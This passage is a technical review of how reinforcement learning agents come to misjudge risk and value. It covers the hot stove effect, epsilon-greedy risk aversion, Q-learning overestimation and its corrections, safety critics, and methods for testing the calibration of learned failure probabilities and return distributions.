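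The reason is that the first two samples keep more weight in the final average when fewer samples follow. If they average +1, ten further samples bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If they average −1, one further sample raises it only to −2/3.

The result holds for any payoff distribution with a true mean u. Let k be the number of first samples, x̄₁ their average, and n(x̄₁) the number of samples the learner takes next, which is at least one. Then the expected final average is

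$$\mathbb{E}[\bar x_2] = u + k\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\bar x_1,\ \frac{1}{k+n(\bar x_1)}\right)$$

(Denrell's printed proof omits the factor k, which doesn't affect the sign.) If a better start always leads to more sampling, the covariance is negative and the learner underestimates on average; if it leads to less, the learner overestimates. Denrell proves the same for a learner that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payoff, as many reinforcement learning agents do. In both cases the bias fades with more samples, but these come slowly once the learner has mostly stopped choosing the option.

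Denrell gave the same sampling rule to Bayesian learners, which take sample size into account. The learners had correct prior beliefs, and the options' true averages varied around zero. The learners' beliefs averaged exactly zero, so there was no bias overall, but 53.4% of them ended with a belief below zero. That share was 57.7% when the variance of the payoffs was five times as large. The average was still zero because the low beliefs were based on few samples and stayed close to the prior, while the high beliefs were fewer but more extreme.

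Denrell describes this majority as underestimating, but he compares each learner's belief with the average option rather than the one that learner faces. In his model, a learner's final belief is the midpoint of a symmetric distribution, so the true average of its own option is equally likely to lie above or below that belief. A Bayesian learner therefore stays calibrated even when its beliefs determine how much it observes, provided its prior is right.

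### How epsilon-greedy learning becomes risk-averse

Designers usually add some exploration. An *epsilon-greedy* learner picks an option at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the option with the best average so far. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that this learner can still come to prefer the less variable of two options with equal averages.

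Their theorem assumes that ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, so the learner never stops trying any option. It also assumes that one option has a fixed payoff, that no other option has a higher average payoff, and that the other options' payoffs follow symmetric, continuous distributions. Under these conditions, the probability that the learner picks the fixed option tends to 1. By their definition, a risk-neutral learner would end up choosing options with equal averages equally often. In their simulations, relaxing the symmetry condition or making the safer option slightly variable reduced the risk aversion but did not eliminate it.

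Suppose the safe option pays 0, and consider the running total of payoffs from the risky option. While the total is positive, the learner picks the risky option in almost every round, so the total keeps changing and sooner or later falls below zero. Once the total is negative, the learner tries the risky option only when it explores. With two options and an exploration rate of ε = 1/t in round t, the chance that it tries the risky option in round 1,000 is then 1 in 2,000. The total changes so rarely when it is negative that it stays below zero nearly all the time.

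Because the learner keeps exploring, its estimates of both options converge on the true averages. Its estimate for the risky option is nearly exact but usually slightly too low. Since it picks the option with the highest estimated average, that small error is enough to make it choose the other option whenever it isn't exploring. This doesn't lower its average reward when the true averages are equal.

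Favouring the safe option lowers the learner's reward when the risky option is better. In one simulation, the safe option gave a reward of 0 and the risky one gave anything between −1 and 1.2 with equal likelihood, for an average of 0.1. A third option always gave −1. In theory, the learner is guaranteed to settle on the risky option eventually, but it first favoured the safe one for a long time. The first try of the risky option gives a reward below zero 45% of the time, and correcting a bad first impression can be slow. If the learner explores at random with probability ε = 1/t in round t, and has come to prefer the safe option, it can expect only about 2.3 exploratory tries of the risky one between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000.

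The learner avoids noise in its feedback, which may have nothing to do with danger. Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, point out that a recommendation algorithm could favour a platform's own products just because the platform measures their fit with customers more accurately. Such a learner is risk-averse, but for none of the reasons that would make risk aversion prudent.

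*When Greedy Wins* (2025) tested language models on problems where the learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Language models often default to greedy choices on these problems, and learners that explore less should do worse. Training improved the models' scores, but the paper links the gains to more sophisticated ways of exploiting options that already looked good.

### Two ways to restore neutrality

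Haupt and Narayanan offer two corrections. The first reweights the data. The learner divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which it chose that option at the time:

$$\hat\mu_a = \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{t:\,a_t=a} \frac{r_t}{\sqrt{\pi_{a,t}}}$$

Here N is the number of times the learner has chosen option a, r is the payoff, and π is the probability of choosing that option. A payoff from an option that had a 1% chance of selection is multiplied by ten. When the running total is below zero, it then moves a hundredth as often as when it is above zero, but in steps ten times as large, so its variance per round is the same on both sides and it spends half its time on each. Dividing by π instead of its square root, the usual way to get an unbiased estimate, overcorrects. Steps below zero become a hundred times as large and the total leaves that region too quickly. In simulations,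 the learner came to prefer risk, so an unbiased estimate did not produce risk-neutral choices.

The proof covers two options with equal averages, one of them fixed, and requires ε to shrink more slowly than 1/√t. In simulations, the correction failed when ε fell as 1/t, and also when a third, worse option was present.

The other correction is to make the learner optimistic by adding a bonus of ρ√(log t / N) to each option's average payoff, where t is the round, N is the number of times the option has been tried, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. At round 1,000 with ρ = 2, an option with three tries gets a bonus of about 3.0, and one with 997 tries gets about 0.17. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the learner will soon return to the less-tried option, however bad its first payoffs were. The correction works for any number of options with equal average payoffs, provided ρ is large enough,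 but the risk aversion came back at ρ = 0.02.

Optimism works by making the agent try an option more often after it has turned out badly. This is reasonable for a drone that a workshop can repair, but if a crash destroys the drone, the extra tries may do far more harm than the bias did.

### Disasters too rare to appear in the record

With rare disasters, the learner first errs in the opposite direction. An event with a 1% probability per trial has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never occurring in 100 independent trials, and a learner that estimates risk by counting will then put the risk at zero. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 trials without the event rule out only rates above about 3%. A learner needs about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% event at least once.

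Suppose the ridge instead earns 14 on most days, but 1 day in 100 brings a crash that loses 600. Its average is then 7.86, well below the valley's 10. A drone that starts on the ridge and then follows the higher observed average will stay there until its first crash. For the first 68 days, most such drones have not crashed and prefer the worse route.

A crash on any of the first 100 flights pulls the ridge's average below 10, so the drone moves to the valley and stops learning about the ridge. If the crash comes on flight 20, the drone estimates the risk at one in 20, or 5%, which is five times the true rate, and it gathers no more data to correct the estimate. After 100 days, 37% of drones put the crash rate at zero and the rest put it at 1% or more. The mean estimate is about 4.4%. The same rule makes some drones far too confident and others far too pessimistic, and a crash can change a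 drone from overconfident to pessimistic in a day.

If a crash destroys the drone, every drone still flying has a clean record, whatever the true crash rate, so these records can only make the risk look too low. An agent can avoid treating a clean record as proof of safety by starting from a prior. If it began with every crash rate equally likely, it would estimate a rate of 1/102, or about 1%, after 100 clean flights. Other methods make an agent cautious before a hazard has appeared.

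### What decides the direction of the error

The direction of the bias depends mostly on the shape of the payoffs. If an option's payoffs are symmetric, early results are as likely to overstate its value as to understate it, but the learner tends to drop options that disappoint, which makes it too cautious overall. If an option has rare large losses, most short records make it look better than it is, and the learner keeps choosing it until a loss arrives. If it has rare large gains, most short records are disappointing, and the learner gives up before the gain that would have justified choosing it.

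Denrell's earlier paper, *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), gives a formal theory of this. A risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble with the same average, even if it explores optimally. Some of this caution is therefore reasonable, because the expected loss from retrying a disappointing option can exceed the expected benefit of learning whether it is really bad. When the gamble instead has rare large losses, the learner can become risk-seeking.

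The bias depends on both the number of trials and the rarity of the loss. If the crash risk is 1% per flight, nearly every drone is overconfident after 10 flights, but after 1,000, almost all of those that started on the ridge have crashed and left it.

Denrell's model implies that an agent takes more risks when it also sees the results of options it didn't take, which fits experiments with people. If a weather station reported the wind on the coast every day, the drone's estimate would no longer depend on where it flew, and the hot stove effect would disappear. But a station on the ridge could still miss rare events, because 100 days of reports have a 37% chance of containing no dangerous gust.

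Selection among many agents can push risk preferences in the opposite direction from individual learning. In the simulations of *Experiential Learning, Competitive Selection, and Downside Risk*, learning from experience led in the long run to a weak preference for options with downside risk, while competition that eliminated poor performers led to a strong aversion to it. Fatal losses change which agents remain, even though the agents that suffer them can't learn from them.

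### Timid mice and hazard beliefs

An animal that starts out pessimistic enough can also avoid something without ever having a bad experience with it. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, studied this possibility with data from an earlier experiment by Akiti and colleagues, who put a new object into an arena that 26 mice already knew. The object was harmless and brought no reward.

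All the mice first approached the object cautiously, with the nose towards it and the tail behind. Twelve "brave" mice later switched to approaching with the tail exposed, visited often for a while, and then lost interest. Five "intermediate" mice also switched but kept visiting at a steady rate. Nine "timid" mice never switched but kept making short, cautious visits.

Shen and Dayan fitted a model in which each mouse believes that a predator might detect it, with a risk that grows the longer it stays at the object. Curiosity draws the mouse in, runs down during visits and recovers between them. Each visit without an attack lowers the mouse's estimate of the hazard, by an amount that depends on how firmly it held its initial belief. Suppose two mice both start with an estimate of 20%, but the first holds it as firmly as if it were based on 2 past visits and the second as if it were based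 on 50. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate falls to 3.3% and the second's only to 16.7%.

In the model fits, brave mice held their beliefs loosely and expected little extra danger from long visits. After ten visits, they estimated the hazard to be close to zero. Timid mice firmly believed that long visits were dangerous. They made only short visits, which taught them little about long ones, and their curiosity ran out before their estimates had changed much. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. Their model predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually become confident, but the experiment ended too soon to test this.

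The same behaviour could also reflect risk aversion, which the model expressed as a CVaR level for each mouse. A timid mouse could be fitted with a pessimistic belief and mild risk aversion, or with a more optimistic belief and stronger aversion. Differences in hazard beliefs alone fitted all the mice equally well, but differences in risk aversion alone did not, so beliefs explain more of the behaviour. A comparison group of nine mice that already knew the object behaved like the bravest of the others. The model fitted them with lower hazard estimates, as expected, but also with less risk aversion, which is odd if risk aversion is a stable trait.

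In the published reviews, one reviewer noted that a prior belief should fade with experience while risk aversion should last, but that the data could not separate the two. Shen and Dayan softened their abstract in response. Another reviewer doubted that such a simple task could identify a mouse's internal states, and called the model only a hypothesis at this stage. That reviewer also asked whether the mice had any way of knowing that the arena was safe. Shen and Dayan replied that the mice had spent more time in the centre of the arena before the object arrived, which suggests that the mice were avoiding the object and not the place. Shen and Dayan also accepted that a mouse could behave the same way by following a ready-made habit, without calculating probabilities. They suggest separating belief from risk aversion by following the same animals through a series of new environments.

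## Why learned values come out too high

An agent can sample its options evenly, average the results correctly and still end up with values that are too high. The error arises when it takes the highest of several estimates, because luck is more likely to have inflated that one. This makes the agent too optimistic about the options it prefers, whereas the hot stove effect mostly makes learners too pessimistic about options they have given up.

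### The maximum of noisy estimates

After an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, Q-learning updates its estimate Q(s, a) by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bias enters through the maximum. If each estimate carries a random error ε that averages zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a')+\varepsilon_{a'}\big)\big] \;\ge\; \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

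Suppose a state offers ten actions, all worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent standard normal errors. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, and the update uses that as the state's value. With two actions, the highest averages about 0.56. The bias is largest when the actions are equally good and small when one is far better than the rest, because noise then rarely changes which estimate is highest.

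Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if the errors for m equally good actions sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is still at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high. This holds whether the errors come from chance, from a neural network that fits the data badly, or from states the agent has rarely seen.

When outcomes are random, the bias also makes the drone underestimate risk. Suppose it has ten mountain routes like the ridge, each worth 11.6 a day with a 10% crash rate, and has flown each one ten times. There is a 98.6% chance that at least one route has had no crashes. The drone then values its best-looking route at 14 a day and estimates its crash risk at zero. Even after a hundred flights on each route, the best-looking one still appears to earn about 12.6 a day, with crashes on under 6% of days.

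More variable rewards make the overestimate larger. *ADDQ* (2025) shows that when k equally good actions have rewards with standard deviation σ, the bias after n episodes is at least of the order σ√(k log k)/√n. Each action gets about n/k tries, so its average is off by roughly σ√(k/n), and picking the highest of k such averages multiplies the error by about √(log k). Doubling the standard deviation doubles this bound, and the agent then needs four times as many episodes to bring it back down.

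### How the error travels backwards

Bootstrapping makes an inflated value in one state part of the target for the states before it. Suppose every state offers ten actions, no action ever earns a reward, and the estimates used in each update have new, independent standard normal errors. The average estimate m settles where m = γ(m + 1.54), where 1.54 is the expected maximum of the ten errors. This gives about 14 at γ = 0.9 and 152 at γ = 0.99, although every true value is 0. This is an extreme case, since errors normally shrink as data accumulates. But *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind, in which adding zero-mean noise to the estimates inside the Q-learning target made the values converge above the optimal ones.

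In practice, the errors in learned values differ between states, so bootstrapping spreads false information about which states are better. If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose correctly. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate error bounds for overestimates and underestimates. The maximum can amplify overestimates, while the bound for underestimates is tighter. Lee cautions that this compares upper bounds, so the asymmetry need not hold in every run.

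Many agents don't take an explicit maximum. In an *actor-critic* method, one network (the actor) picks actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. Training adjusts the actor towards actions the critic rates more highly. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved that, under some basic assumptions, this also produces overestimates. The actor moves towards actions that the critic overrates, and the critic's estimates for those actions then enter its next training targets.

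### Predicted against realised returns

Researchers measure the bias by letting the trained agent act, recording the discounted return it obtains from each state, and subtracting that return from the critic's prediction. A positive average difference means overestimation. On two simulated walking tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues compared a critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the average return over 1,000 episodes and found clear overestimation.

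Van Hasselt and colleagues had earlier tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on 49 Atari video games. It overestimated values in all of them. The games were deterministic, so chance in the environment could not have caused the bias. In two games, the agent's scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply.

More recently, *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) tested Double DQN, a corrected version of DQN, on 57 Atari games with some randomness added. Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of them.

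This checks calibration only on average. A critic whose estimates are 10 too high in half the states and 10 too low in the other half would pass. So would a critic that estimates the mean return correctly but is badly wrong about how much returns vary.

### Double estimators

An agent can avoid the bias by choosing the best action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), proposed this after finding that ordinary Q-learning did very badly in some random environments. The agent keeps two estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and picks one at random to update at each step. When it updates Q₁, the target is

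$$r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big)$$

In the example with ten worthless actions, the action with the highest Q₁ value is still overestimated by Q₁, but Q₂'s error for that action is independent of Q₁'s and averages zero, so the bias disappears.

When the actions differ in value, the correction makes the estimate too low. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, again with standard normal errors. The worse action has the higher Q₁ estimate 24% of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.76, compared with a true maximum of 1 and an average of 1.20 for the ordinary maximum.

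*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that this underestimation can keep an agent stuck at values that are too low. In the paper's example, the agent can stay in a state for a reward of 1.1 per step or move to one that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. With errors of at most 1 in each estimate, double Q-learning can settle at a value of about 100 or 101 for the first state. Near those values the two actions look almost equally good, so noise keeps leading the agent to move when it should stay, which keeps the value low. Ren and colleagues add that an agent can eventually escape such points, but that getting stuck may seriously slow its learning.

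Double DQN uses an older copy of its network for the second set of estimates, which avoids training another network. In van Hasselt and colleagues' tests, it raised the median score across the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's score. But the copy makes many of the same errors as the original, which is why overestimation persisted in Nagarajan and colleagues' tests. Their version trains two sets of estimates that share most of one network. It reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games, scored higher in 47, and raised a typical score across games by 31%. When they used two separate networks, the values were often too low and the gain fell to 23%. Giving each separate network its own data lowered the estimates further and hurt scores badly, so a smaller bias does not guarantee better play.

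### From two critics to a learned penalty

Fujimoto and colleagues found that double estimators left too much bias in actor-critic agents, so they trained two critics and used the lower estimate:

$$r + \gamma \min\big\{Q_1(s',a'),\ Q_2(s',a')\big\}$$

If the actor picks the best of ten worthless actions according to Q₁, and Q₂'s errors are independent, the minimum of Q₁ and Q₂ averages −0.05, while Q₁ alone averages 1.54. If the state has only one action, no selection inflates the estimate, but the minimum still averages −0.56. The paper's agent outperformed the best existing methods on every task tested, and taking the minimum became standard practice.

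They argued that underestimation is much less harmful, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't pass their values on. But underrated actions may stay underrated, as in the hot stove effect.

Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates is all or nothing. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020), by Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, introduced a method that gives finer control. Each critic predicts a set of *quantiles*, values that mark out the distribution of possible returns. The method pools the quantiles from all the critics, drops the highest, typically about 8%, and averages the rest to form the target. This improved results on every task in a standard set of simulated robots, including a 25% gain on the hardest, a running humanoid. Dropping too many quantiles leads to underestimation, and the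 right number differs between tasks, as *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out.

In *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2023) argued that no fixed correction can work throughout training. In ten runs of each of two simple agents, the measured bias varied between tasks, between stages of training and between runs of the same task. Their method subtracts β times the average gap between critics from the critics' average estimate, and learns β during training. With two critics, β = 0.5 gives the ordinary minimum. To adjust β, the method compares new targets with the critic's predictions for actions stored from earlier in training, which the current actor did not choose for their high estimates. β rises if the targets are higher on average and falls if they are lower. On the humanoid task, the agent reached a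 score of 5,000 more than nine times faster than a standard agent that uses the minimum.

The method can therefore correct its own overshoot, but only if the critic's predictions for the stored actions are unbiased. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that this condition may fail with deep networks, because the critic that the method uses as its reference also learns from biased targets.

### Pessimism based on chance

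The gap between critics reflects knowledge uncertainty. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, instead bases the correction on chance uncertainty and needs only one critic. That critic predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each action, where σ measures how much the one-step target varies because of random rewards, random transitions and changes in the actor. Leaving out a term that rewards varied actions, the target is

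$$r + \gamma\,\big[\,\mu(s',a') - \beta\,\sigma(s',a')\,\big]$$

The actor is trained to maximise the same reduced value. Özalp compared the agent with three others that use two critics, and it scored highest on four of nine tasks. It beat one of the three, which had a similar critic but took the minimum of two estimates instead of subtracting βσ, on eight tasks. That comparison somewhat favours Özalp's agent, because Özalp chose β for each task by its final score, while the minimum has no such setting.

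The choice of β matters a great deal, as scores from Özalp's tests show:

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 1,132 | 2,643 | 3,364 |
| Walking robot | 4,299 | 5,842 | 5,539 |
| Swimming robot | 104 | 70 | 46 |
| Spacecraft landing in wind | 266 | 157 | −78 |

The hopping robot does best with the strongest pessimism (the highest β), but the same setting makes the spacecraft fail completely. As β rose, the learned values fell below the realised returns, and Özalp attributes the poor scores at high β to this underestimation. For now, a designer can find the right β only by trial and error.

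### Whether pessimism amounts to prudence

All these corrections make an agent value some actions below its own best estimate, which looks like caution. Nauman and Cygan (2024), in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, take the resemblance seriously. They start from the fact that the minimum of two numbers equals their mean minus half the gap between them. If the critics value an action at 100 and 80, the minimum is 90 − 10 = 80. They then treat the critics' estimates as the possible outcomes of a gamble. An agent with exponential utility −e^(−2bV), where b is positive, values such a gamble at its *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount it would accept instead:

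$$V^c \approx \text{mean}(V) - b\cdot\text{variance}(V)$$

On this reading, an agent trained with pessimistic critics maximises expected utility with a fixed aversion to risk, and the size of the penalty reflects how strong that aversion is. This explains why its policy can differ from the one with the highest expected return even after training has gone well. Nauman and Cygan built on this idea by training one actor on pessimistic values for learning and another on optimistic values for exploration, and their agent learned faster than the standard ones.

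The formula matches the minimum only loosely. If the gap between the critics doubles, the minimum deducts twice as much, while the formula deducts four times as much. Nauman and Cygan note this difference between standard deviation and variance.

A more serious difficulty is that the "gamble" is a disagreement between critics, which may have little to do with how much real returns vary. Suppose both of the drone's critics correctly value a day on the ridge at 11.6, but one values the valley at 8 and the other at 12. The minimum is then higher for the ridge, although the drone crashes there one day in ten and always earns 10 in the valley. A drone with enough aversion to real risk would take the valley. With more data, the critics should agree on the valley and the penalty should vanish, whereas an aversion to crashes would remain after a million flights. Taking the minimum is closer to the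 ambiguity aversion that Grau-Moya and colleagues describe, with the two critics as the candidate models. But the critics are poor candidates because they learn from the same data. If that data contains no crash, both can value the ridge at 14, and taking the minimum gives no protection.

Corrections based on the spread of returns do respond to real risk. For a single accurate critic, dropping the top 8% of a day's outcomes gives the CVaR at α = 0.92, which lowers the ridge's value from 11.6 to 11.4. Özalp tested the effect of βσ in a small navigation task where the direct path crosses a danger zone with occasional penalties. The direct path has the best average return, but agents with a higher β tended to go around the zone. Özalp ran only one agent for each β, as an illustration. If the goal is total reward, this detour is imprudent, and the designer may have chosen that β only to keep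 training stable.

A correction for estimation error succeeds when predicted returns match realised ones on average. Risk aversion intentionally sets an action's value below its average return, so it looks like underestimation in the same comparison. If one penalty both corrects error and adds caution, a designer can't tell whether a low value reflects a mistake by the critic or intended caution. Özalp notes that most risk-sensitive methods apply pessimism only to the actor. The designer can then still check the critic's predictions against realised returns, and can set the degree of caution separately.

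## Learned failure probabilities and return distributions, and how well they match outcomes

A critic can predict an agent's average return correctly without estimating how likely a disaster is. Researchers have therefore trained critics that estimate risk directly. A *safety critic* predicts the chance that the agent will fail at some point. *Distributional reinforcement learning* predicts the probability distribution of returns instead of only their average. Both usually learn by bootstrapping. An agent can earn a good average score even if its risk estimates are badly calibrated.

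### Safety critics

*Learning to be Safe* (2020) describes an agent that learns a safety critic, which estimates the chance that an action will lead to failure. On new tasks, the agent avoids actions for which this estimate is too high. In simulated control problems, it failed substantially less often while learning than agents trained with earlier methods.

Write F(s, a) for the critic's estimate, and let d be 1 if a step ends in failure and 0 otherwise. After a step to state s′, where the policy next takes action a′, the usual update is

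$$F(s,a) \leftarrow F(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,d + (1-d)\,\gamma F(s',a') - F(s,a)\,\big]$$

A failure gives a target of 1. After a safe step, the target is the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose the current state's estimate is 0.20, the next state's is 0.30, the learning rate η is 0.1, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). A safe step raises the current state's estimate to 0.21, and a failure raises it to 0.28.

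With γ = 1, F is the probability of ever failing. With a lower γ it is not, because each safe step before the failure multiplies F by γ. At γ = 0.95, an action that is certain to cause failure on the next step has F = 1, but one that is certain to cause failure 50 steps later has F = 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077. An action with a 7.7% chance of immediate failure and no risk afterwards has the same F. An agent that accepts any action with F below 0.1 will accept both.

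The discounted score is the probability that the agent fails before a hypothetical cutoff, which has a 5% chance of occurring after each safe step. Even if the critic has learned this probability perfectly, it will be too low when compared with the share of episodes that end in failure.

Removing the discount causes a different problem. The drone never crashes in the valley, so without discounting, its failure estimate F there only has to satisfy F = F. Any number satisfies this, so a critic that starts at 0.5 will stay at 0.5. With γ = 0.95 the equation becomes F = 0.95F, and zero is the only solution. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) examines critics that only label actions safe or unsafe. Their equation can have infinitely many solutions, though all but one still identify regions where the agent can avoid failure forever. According to the paper,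 approximating the problem can drastically affect the critic's accuracy.

A designer can avoid both problems by fixing a horizon. The chance of failing within k steps is d + (1 − d) times the chance of failing within k − 1 steps from the next state, averaged over outcomes. This is a true probability, and an evaluator can check it after k steps. But the critic then has to learn an estimate for every horizon up to k.

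Some safety critics aren't designed to output calibrated probabilities. The critic in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) predicts the smallest safety margin along the agent's path, which is negative if the path ever becomes unsafe. An evaluator can check the sign but has no probability to compare with the observed failure rate. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the chance of failure so that the agent explores more carefully. Its points on a reliability diagram should therefore lie below the diagonal, and the diagram can't show how much of the gap is intentional.

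*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes a one-sided standard that would allow cautious predictions. An event with predicted probability p must occur at least a fraction p of the time. For example, a critic that predicts a 90% chance of a safe flight passes when 97% of flights are safe. A critic that gives every flight a zero chance of being safe also passes, so the standard needs a separate check that the predictions are informative.

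### Learning the spread of returns

The most common way to learn a distribution of returns is to learn its quantiles. The critic keeps m numbers θ₁ to θₘ for each state. The i-th should settle where a fraction τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m) of returns lie below it. With ten quantiles, the levels are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, use this update:

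$$\theta_i(s) \leftarrow \theta_i(s) + \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[\tau_i - \mathbf{1}\{\,r+\gamma\theta_j(s') < \theta_i(s)\,\}\Big]$$

After each step, the agent adds its reward to each of the next state's discounted quantiles, which gives m targets. For each quantile of the current state, it then computes the share of targets below it, and moves the quantile up if that share is smaller than τᵢ or down if it is larger.

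For a single day on the ridge, with nothing afterwards, all the targets equal that day's reward. If every quantile starts at 0, a good day moves the quantile at level 0.05 up by 0.05η and a crash moves it down by 0.95η. Nine days in ten are good, so the average movement is (0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.95)η = −0.05η, and the quantile falls to −10. At level 0.15 the average movement is +0.05η, and the quantile rises to 14, as do those at higher levels. The critic ends with one quantile at −10 and nine at 14, and their mean of 11.6 equals the true mean reward.

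If the critic has only four quantiles, the lowest level is 0.125 and all four estimates rise to 14, so the crash disappears from the learned distribution however much data the agent collects. A critic with m quantiles misses any bad outcome less likely than 1/(2m), which is 2.5% for 20 quantiles.

### Testing the estimates

To test a safety critic, an evaluator freezes the policy, runs fresh episodes, and records each predicted chance of failure and whether the agent failed within the stated horizon. A reliability diagram then compares the predicted chances with the observed failure rates. All the predictions from one episode may share a single outcome, so a thousand predictions from ten episodes give far less evidence than a thousand episodes would. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) advises drawing these diagrams from data not used for training or recalibration,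 so that they can reveal overfitting.

To check a return distribution, the evaluator measures its coverage, the share of new returns that fall between the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles. Overall coverage of 90% can hide differences between situations. If the drone's intervals cover 96% of returns on calm days but only 66% on windy days, and one day in five is windy, overall coverage is still 90%. *Distributional conformal prediction* (2019) makes the same point about wages, where an interval with 90% coverage across all workers may not have 90% coverage for those who left high school early and have no work experience.

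Gan and colleagues tested how often 90% intervals built from quantiles learned by bootstrapping contained the actual return. In one test, they trained 20 quantiles on 400 runs of an artificial process with two states and normally distributed rewards. Each run had 30 steps, the discount factor γ was 0.8, and they checked the intervals at 310 fresh test points. Another test used a continuous state and a neural network with 30 quantiles. Over 50 repetitions of each test, the intervals covered fewer than 90% of returns, whether or not the policy matched the one that produced the training data.

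Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, tested failure probabilities. Their networks look at recent camera images and predict the chance that a vehicle will stay safe over a given number of frames. The results for one of the simpler networks show that the calibration error can be large and tends to grow with the horizon:

| System | Horizon in frames | ECE before recalibration | ECE after |
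|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | 60 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Simulated racing car | 120 | 0.135 | 0.009 |
| Simulated racing car | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Small physical car | 30 | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| Small physical car | 60 | 0.181 | 0.061 |
| Small physical car | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 |

Mao and colleagues recalibrated the predictions for the racing car with isotonic regression, which maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies without changing their order. They then calculated a bound on the remaining error in each bin. The bound averaged about 9 percentage points and held 96% of the time, against a target of 95%.

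The paper's results for a third system, a pole balanced on a cart, are harder to trust. At 30 frames, the paper gives an uncalibrated ECE of 0.74 and a Brier score of 0.19. These figures can't describe the same set of forecasts, because the Brier score would have to be at least the square of the ECE, or 0.55.

*Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (2022) reports much smaller errors for predictions of whether a policy will reach a target the user chooses. The expected calibration error was 0.013 in the strategy game StarCraft 2 and 0.004 in Tamarisk, a simulation of controlling an invasive plant.

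These two studies tested predictors that are separate from the controller whose behavior they predict. Few studies seem to test the critics that agents use to choose actions, particularly safety critics. One likely reason is that researchers compare agents by average reward, which training already produces, while a calibration test needs many more episodes with a frozen policy. An agent can also score well with miscalibrated values as long as it ranks its actions correctly, so researchers seeking higher scores have little reason to check calibration.

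### Why the estimates go wrong

Rare failures leave few examples to learn from. With a thousand episodes, an estimate of the average of the worst 0.1% of outcomes would be based on a single episode.

Bootstrapping can make this much worse. Suppose the drone flies the ridge for a 50-day season, earning 14 on most days but losing 600 in a crash on 1 day in 100. A critic with 20 quantiles for each number of days remaining misses the crash risk on the last day, because 1% is below its 2.5% limit. The targets for the day before build on that estimate, so the critic misses the risk again. The error carries back to the first day, when all 20 quantiles predict a season's return of 700. The true average is 393, and 39% of seasons include at least one crash. If the critic had learned from finished seasons instead, eight of its 20 quantiles would have reflected a crash. Gan and colleagues note that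 the quantile method converges, but not necessarily to the true distribution, so the general theory allows for errors like this.

A critic's estimate can also be wrong because the policy changed after the critic learned it. Suppose an agent walks 20 steps along a cliff edge, and exploration gives it a 2.5% chance per step of randomly moving over the edge. A critic trained on this behaviour correctly learns a 40% chance of falling. If the designer then turns exploration off, the agent never falls, so the 40% estimate is too high.

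An agent that uses the critic to choose actions tends to pick ones whose risk the critic underestimates, as with the drone's ten mountain routes. Estimates that are right on average across all actions are then too low for the ones the agent takes. Calibration tests therefore have to use the policy the agent actually follows, including any rule that filters actions by risk.

Finally, conditions can change between training and use. In *Reinforcement learning for autonomous preparation of Floquet-engineered states* (Bukov, 2018), a Q-learning agent controlled a simulated quantum pendulum that rapid shaking can hold upside down. At each of 120 steps, the agent gave the pendulum one of two sideways kicks or left it alone. A final measurement returned 1 with a probability called the *fidelity*, which measures how close the pendulum is to the target state, and 0 otherwise. The agent estimated each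 action sequence's fidelity from repeated measurements.

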